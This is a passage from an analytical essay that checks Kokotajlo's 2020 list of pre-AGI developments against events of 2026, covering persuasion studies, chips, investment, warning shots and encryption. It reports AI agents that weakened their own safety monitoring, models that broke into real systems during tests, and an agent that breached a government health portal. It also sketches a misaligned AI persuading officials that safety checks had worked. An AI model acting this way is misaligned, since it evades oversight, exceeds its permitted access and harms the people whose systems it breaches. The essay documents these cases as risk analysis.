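AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A short conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. That fits Kokotajlo's worry about conversion less well than his worry about ideologies using the tools on their own followers, though signing a petition takes very little effort.

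In the contest with human experts, AI also increased donations to Save the Children, relative to a control group, by about three times as much as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm did. The money came from a £1 bonus that the researchers had just paid each participant. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either AI or the canvassers.

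Opinions mostly drifted back too. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If opinions had kept reverting at that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, so a small part of the change may be fairly durable. The two studies used different models and issues, though, so this is only suggestive.

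A lasting shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election, but it is far less than a government controlling its population. However, the experiments didn't test a situation like the one Kokotajlo feared. Each person typically had one or two conversations with a persuader who had no stake in their life. A government could decide which chatbots its citizens may use, and could keep up the pressure for years while suppressing opposing arguments. Nobody knows how the effects would add up under those conditions. In a free country, the other side would also have persuasive AI, which might cancel out much of the effect.

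Labeling AI-written text, one of the obvious defences against AI persuasion, looks weak. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved policy views by 9.7 points on average, and that telling readers AI had written them made no significant difference. People seem to resist a chatbot more when they think it is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, AI made people less confident in conspiracy theories by giving them facts, whether they thought they were talking to a machine or a human expert.

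The biggest limit outside experiments is probably attention. The expert study paid people for conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that long. One way around this is AI texting, which campaigns in the 2026 US midterms experimented with, sometimes to persuade, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Another is that voters start conversations themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that millions of Americans were turning to chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

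The right verdict is therefore "in part". The tools exist and are relevant enough that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped run the three Hackenburg studies. But there is no good evidence yet of the lasting control that would have made entry 10 one of the most important on the list.

### Prediction, interpretability and hardware

Prediction tools have improved a great deal in some areas. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Better hurricane forecasts save lives but hardly change anyone's plans for AGI. Kokotajlo had hoped that better forecasting, including lessons from forecasting tournaments, would help people see AGI coming. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*,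 scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters, the people with the best tournament records, were among those who had underestimated progress most.

Interpretability tools can now trace some of the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The entry describes more powerful tools, which would reveal what a system wants and is planning. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. The tools are not yet good enough if the company that built the agents can't explain why they did this.

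Whether entry 2, on hardware, counts as a hit depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Moore's law works out at 41%, so progress by this measure falls a little short of Kokotajlo's definition of dramatic improvement, though it is far from stagnation. Chips have gained more speed on AI work than this figure reflects, because they now do much of it with shorter, less precise numbers. Entry 2 could reasonably count as a hit if those gains are included.

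Consolidation in chip manufacturing has had the effect Kokotajlo described. By common estimates, one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Since 2022 the US government has used the small number of suppliers to restrict China's access to AI hardware, though it has changed the rules several times.

Nobody can know whether there is a hardware overhang or underhang before AGI exists, because that depends on how many chips an AGI needs. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). With so many chips already installed, an AGI that ran on a modest number of them could multiply very quickly, which would be an overhang. But the same hardware would be an underhang if the first AGI needed a large share of the world's chips to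 run one copy.

The remaining entries have not happened. 3D printing has improved, but it hasn't made weapons of mass destruction easy to produce at home, and nanofactories don't exist (entry 5). Solar panels have become much cheaper, but there is no general glut of resources, and data centre developers are struggling to get enough electricity (entry 6). Corporations still rely on courts and ordinary contracts rather than new commitment technology (entry 14). Coordination tools have shown promise in some trials (entry 15). In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that people preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators, but no major institution makes its decisions this way.

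### General models instead of narrow tools

Kokotajlo wrote separate entries for research tools, persuasion tools, theorem provers and language AI, and described several of them as narrow. Some of the successes do look narrow, such as DeepMind's hurricane model, which forecasts weather and can't do much else. But Claude wrote the proofs for the 123 software libraries, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the money for Save the Children, and Claude Fable 5.2 got the score on the coding test. These are versions of one general-purpose model, and for the fundraising the researchers only gave it instructions.

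The main error in the first fifteen entries is that they present these technologies as separate developments. Improvements to general models advanced several of them within a few years of each other. Kokotajlo did see that one entry could help cause others, and he wrote that language AI could help with many kinds of technology. But the list's format still suggests that a future might contain good theorem provers and no persuasion tools, and the button produces many such futures because it draws each entry independently.

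People had less time to prepare for each of these technologies separately than the list implied. It's also harder to restrict only the dangerous ones. A government could have banned a specialised persuasion program without affecting anyone's coding software. Now the same general model can persuade people and write code, so a government would have to regulate what the model may do, or who may use it for which purposes.

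## The economy, public attitudes and the balance of power, checked against 2026

Entries 16 to 47 are mostly about what people and institutions do, so they are harder to check than the technical ones. For example, there is no agreed test for whether a society has become worse at finding the truth. The verdicts below follow the same rules as those for entries 1 to 15.

| Verdict in December 2026 | Entries |
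|---|---|
| Happened | 20 (strategies for influencing AI), 24 (public attention), 25 (investment), 27 (harbinger of AGI), 28 (warning shot), 42 (role of governments and companies) |
| Happened in part | 23 (global catastrophe), 26 (social movements), 36 (automation of labour), 40 (surveillance), 41 (autonomous weapons), 45 (large war) |
| Not happened | 18 (drugs for mental ability), 19 (genetic engineering), 21 (economic collapse), 22 (scientific stagnation), 29 to 32 (brain technologies), 34 (expensive AGI), 35 (slow AGI), 37 (major leak), 43 (destroyed strategic location), 44 (new national centres of research), 46 (civil war or regime change), 47 (world government) |
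| Undecidable | 16 (collective epistemology), 17 (addiction), 33 (weak AGI), 38 (espionage), 39 (counterespionage) |

Twelve of the 32 entries have happened at least in part, but several of those were easy to get right. Kokotajlo worded entries 24, 25 and 42 as shifts that could go either way, so they would have been wrong only if nothing had changed. Entry 23 includes a global pandemic, and he published the list during one. Covid killed millions of people and disrupted chip supplies, but it had little lasting effect on AI research.

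### Investment and the economy

The rush to invest in AGI (entry 25) happened, though companies rather than governments have paid for most of it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made about $410 billion of capital investments in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They plan to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Including SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, the total could reach $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For comparison, the US spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defence. Not all of the companies' money goes towards AGI, since many of the data centres serve existing customers.

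The measured effects on the rest of the economy are small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US GDP. He estimated that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

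Those gains come from people building data centres and spending stock market profits, not from AI doing anyone's work. Furman thought AI was probably starting to raise productivity too, but called the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. US productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. The economists did most of their analysis in June, so they may have missed a more recent change.

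Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with around 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, but it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman also estimated that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the normal trend would predict. Subtracting one number from the other would be misleading, because the second is not a headcount and the construction work ends when the buildings are finished.

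So automation (entry 36) has sped up in some kinds of work, such as programming, without the social upheaval or dramatic growth that Kokotajlo mentioned. Layoffs may come later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If that holds, companies could replace workers with AI faster in a recession. Kokotajlo did not mention this possible effect of an economic collapse (entry 21).

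There has been no collapse, although investors are nervous. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value on one day in October, and four of the five big spenders spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses generated. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off US growth in the following year. That would be a slowdown, not a recession or a global collapse. He stressed that this was only one model.

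### Could decisive change come before growth?

Six months after the list, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that figures like these don't show that AI is still far from changing anything decisive. He thought that people planning for AI should care about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks. That point might come years before economic growth speeds up.

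He argues that AI capabilities would cause both events, but that these may be different capabilities and may take different amounts of time to have their effects. Anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to explain why the capabilities and the delays should match.

Kokotajlo gave several reasons why they might not. To speed up the whole world economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, which takes years. Politics can change faster. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. A misaligned system might only need to convince officials that the safety measures applied to it had worked and that the critics were paranoid, because delay would then work in its favor.

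He also pointed out that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth did not really take off until about 1850. In the comments on the essay, a critic cited data suggesting that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries was a better measure than world GDP, but thought most of his points still held. He said the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerated, and never claimed that it would come first.

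One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some growth should show up first. Kokotajlo replied that AI might have to automate something like 30% of human tasks (an illustrative figure) to accelerate growth, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one point of no return. His argument makes weak growth figures less reassuring, but they still aren't a sign that a point of no return is close.

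He accepted that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a much better measure. The nearest figure in Furman's analysis covers seven companies involved in the AI buildout. Their value has more than tripled since ChatGPT launched in 2022, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. But share prices reflect expected profits, which investors may be wrong about.

Kokotajlo has since gone further, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI companies will automate their own research first, so most people will still be doing their jobs in much the same way when AI becomes superintelligent. This is in slight tension with the list's premise that the world will be importantly different by then. The two views are compatible only because the list's test is strategic relevance, and the world can change a great deal for people planning for AGI while still looking ordinary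 to most workers.

### Attention and warning shots

Public attention to AGI (entry 24) has risen far above its 2020 level, and the language of government has changed too. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a December 2026 press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that refers to "Frontier SI companies", where SI presumably means superintelligence.

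The best ways of influencing AI (entry 20) have changed too. People who worry about AI risk can now work in government institutes that did not exist in 2020, or reach a large audience directly. Kokotajlo's example of an unorthodox strategy was writing Harry Potter fan fiction to draw teenagers into AI safety. He later published a story of his own, *AI 2027*, and about a million people visited its website in the first few weeks.

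Entry 27 requires only that a "relevant minority" find the evidence for imminent AGI compelling, and many researchers at the leading companies already do. Social movements (entry 26) are at an earlier stage. Groups such as PauseAI campaign to stop companies from developing more powerful systems, and a few small groups campaign for AI rights, but neither cause has become a mass movement on the scale of Kokotajlo's examples, such as communism.

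The 2026 incidents are the best candidates for a warning shot (entry 28). OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, though a sceptic could blame the people who set up the tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

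There are some signs of the extra work on AI risk that the entry suggested might follow. The companies investigated and published their own failures. The US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Anthropic's chief executive asked the US government for a limited exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. But chatbot subscribers then sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

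Companies have not slowed their investment. Fitzgerald calculated that the four largest spenders invested 22% more in the third quarter than in the second. The incidents seem to have led to more disclosure and more talks without visibly slowing the race. It's hard to say how much of the response they caused, because AI was becoming much more capable at the same time, which alone would have worried governments.

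### Public reasoning and addiction

The evidence on collective epistemology (entry 16) is hard to interpret. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 40% in 2020 to 28% in 2025. This could mean that people have lost a shared source of facts, or that they have become rightly sceptical of a source that was never very good.

Experts also disagree about what AI will do to public reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect the overall effect to be positive, partly because AI can check facts and make forecasts. But they worry that people who know AI can argue for anything will stop listening even to good arguments. Experiments on how easily a chatbot changes people's minds would not detect this effect.

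The rise in social media use that Kokotajlo noted under addiction (entry 17) did not last. In industry surveys, average use was around 150 minutes a day in 2022 and about 141 in early 2025, slightly below the figure he cited. People now also spend time with AI companions, and researchers disagree about whether these relieve loneliness or deepen it. No study has shown the slowdown in science or the economy that would have made this entry important for AGI.

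### Encryption, war and the role of governments

Entries 38 and 39 are about whether spies or the people trying to stop them will gain the advantage. Kokotajlo imagined that quantum computers might break current encryption methods and that "post-quantum" methods might resist them. In late 2026, AI systems started finding weaknesses in encryption by doing mathematics, a route he did not list.

On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the mathematical puzzles behind several of the new methods. Its model had found a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain kinds of lattice problems. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* that the findings are theoretical and don't threaten current systems. On 3 December the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained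 confident in its standards.

US security agencies were more concerned about separate discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them privately. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that these affect some of the encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nonetheless told the operators of classified networks to move to post-quantum methods faster. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should switch quickly anyway.

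It's impossible to tell which side is winning while the discoveries are secret and successful spies keep their results secret too. AI has also helped defenders, for example by verifying software. A leading company might lose its secrets even without any new technology. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that security staff at AI companies assume China has already penetrated them. He said the companies avoid some strict precautions, such as keeping research teams separate, because these would slow them down.

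The encryption discoveries also show how the role of governments is changing (entry 42). According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the NSA has halted cryptography research by the AI labs and proposed rules for future work. Companies still own the chips, train the models and decide when to release them, so governments have not nationalised AI, but security agencies have begun to decide what some of the models may work on.

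Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 started a large war (entry 45) and led to a rapid expansion in drones (entry 41). Kokotajlo noted in the same interview that Ukraine was making several million drones a year. People still pilot most of them, although some can steer themselves for the last part of an attack. The war has pushed armies towards using AI, but it hasn't drawn the leading AI companies away from basic research, which a war between the US and China might do.

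Most of the other possible shifts in power have not happened. No world government has formed, nobody has destroyed a major technology hub or chip factory, and the US and China still lead AI research. No AI company has had a leak on the scale of Snowden's.

### Brain technologies and weak AGI

Entries 29 to 32 are about routes to AI through biology. Researchers mapped all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and brain implants now let some paralysed people control computers. Neither has had much influence on AI, which advanced through larger models, more data and better training. A reader on LessWrong argued that even a complete map may not be enough, because in the worm *C. elegans*, hormone-like chemicals keep changing how the connections work, and a wiring diagram doesn't show these chemicals. Enhancing human minds has also had little influence on AI, although some companies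 now offer to screen embryos for predicted intelligence.

Weak AGI (entry 33) is defined as a system that can learn and perform all human tasks, though it may be worse at them than a skilled person. Whether it has arrived depends mostly on how strictly one reads that definition. Today's general models write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject, often far better than the definition requires, and they can pick up many new tasks from a few examples.

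The case against the weak AGI label rests on the words "all" and "learn" in its definition. People do physical work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. People also keep learning on the job for years from relatively little experience. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo treated that kind of learning as something AI companies would still need breakthroughs to achieve. A defender of the label could reply that a clumsy robot is merely bad at physical tasks, which the definition allows.

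It is harder to argue that expensive AGI (entry 34), which would be more intelligent than any human but cost vastly more to run, exists in 2026. Some unreleased models outperform the best mathematicians on particular problems, but that doesn't make them more intelligent in general. Companies also sell their leading public models for far less than the $10,000 per hour of thought that Kokotajlo imagined in his GDP essay.

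The list covers the period before *advanced* AGI, so that period would not be over just because today's models counted as weak AGI. But someone who thinks they already count as advanced AGI has to conclude that the period is over and that every "not happened" in the table is final.

### What the list left out

The clearest omission from the list is progress in algorithms, which Kokotajlo agreed in 2020 to add. The commenter who raised it suggested that better methods might train a model like GPT-3 with a thousandth of the computation, which now looks like a good guess. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency would rise about 1,300-fold in the six and a half years since the list appeared, while chips that improve by 30% a year would gain less than sixfold. The threefold rate may not hold for the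 whole period, but even a much lower one would have justified an entry next to the two on hardware.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also surveys many ways the world could change, so it is useful for finding other gaps in Kokotajlo's list. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe "grand challenges", developments whose handling could significantly affect the value of the future. Many are on Kokotajlo's list in some form, including persuasion, surveillance, binding commitments, autonomous weapons and world government, but others are missing. For instance, he mentioned asteroid mining only as a source of cheap materials, while they discuss how the first country or company to exploit space might come to dominate the rest.

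The comparison is a little unfair, since MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with what happens once AI can replace human researchers, and Kokotajlo's list stops at advanced AGI. Some of the challenges they discuss, such as settling other star systems, were never likely to arrive before then. But they argue that others would arrive early, such as a small group using AI to seize power. They think this should be easier than an AI takeover because the AI would have willing human help. Kokotajlo included regime change and mentioned that autonomous weapons could stabilise totalitarian governments, but he had no entry for a president or company director using loyal AI systems to take control, or for engineered pathogens.

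He also paid little attention to the rules a world full of AI agents would need. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask who should be liable when an agent causes harm, and what should happen if it crosses a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal, and the government did not find out until September, as Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.
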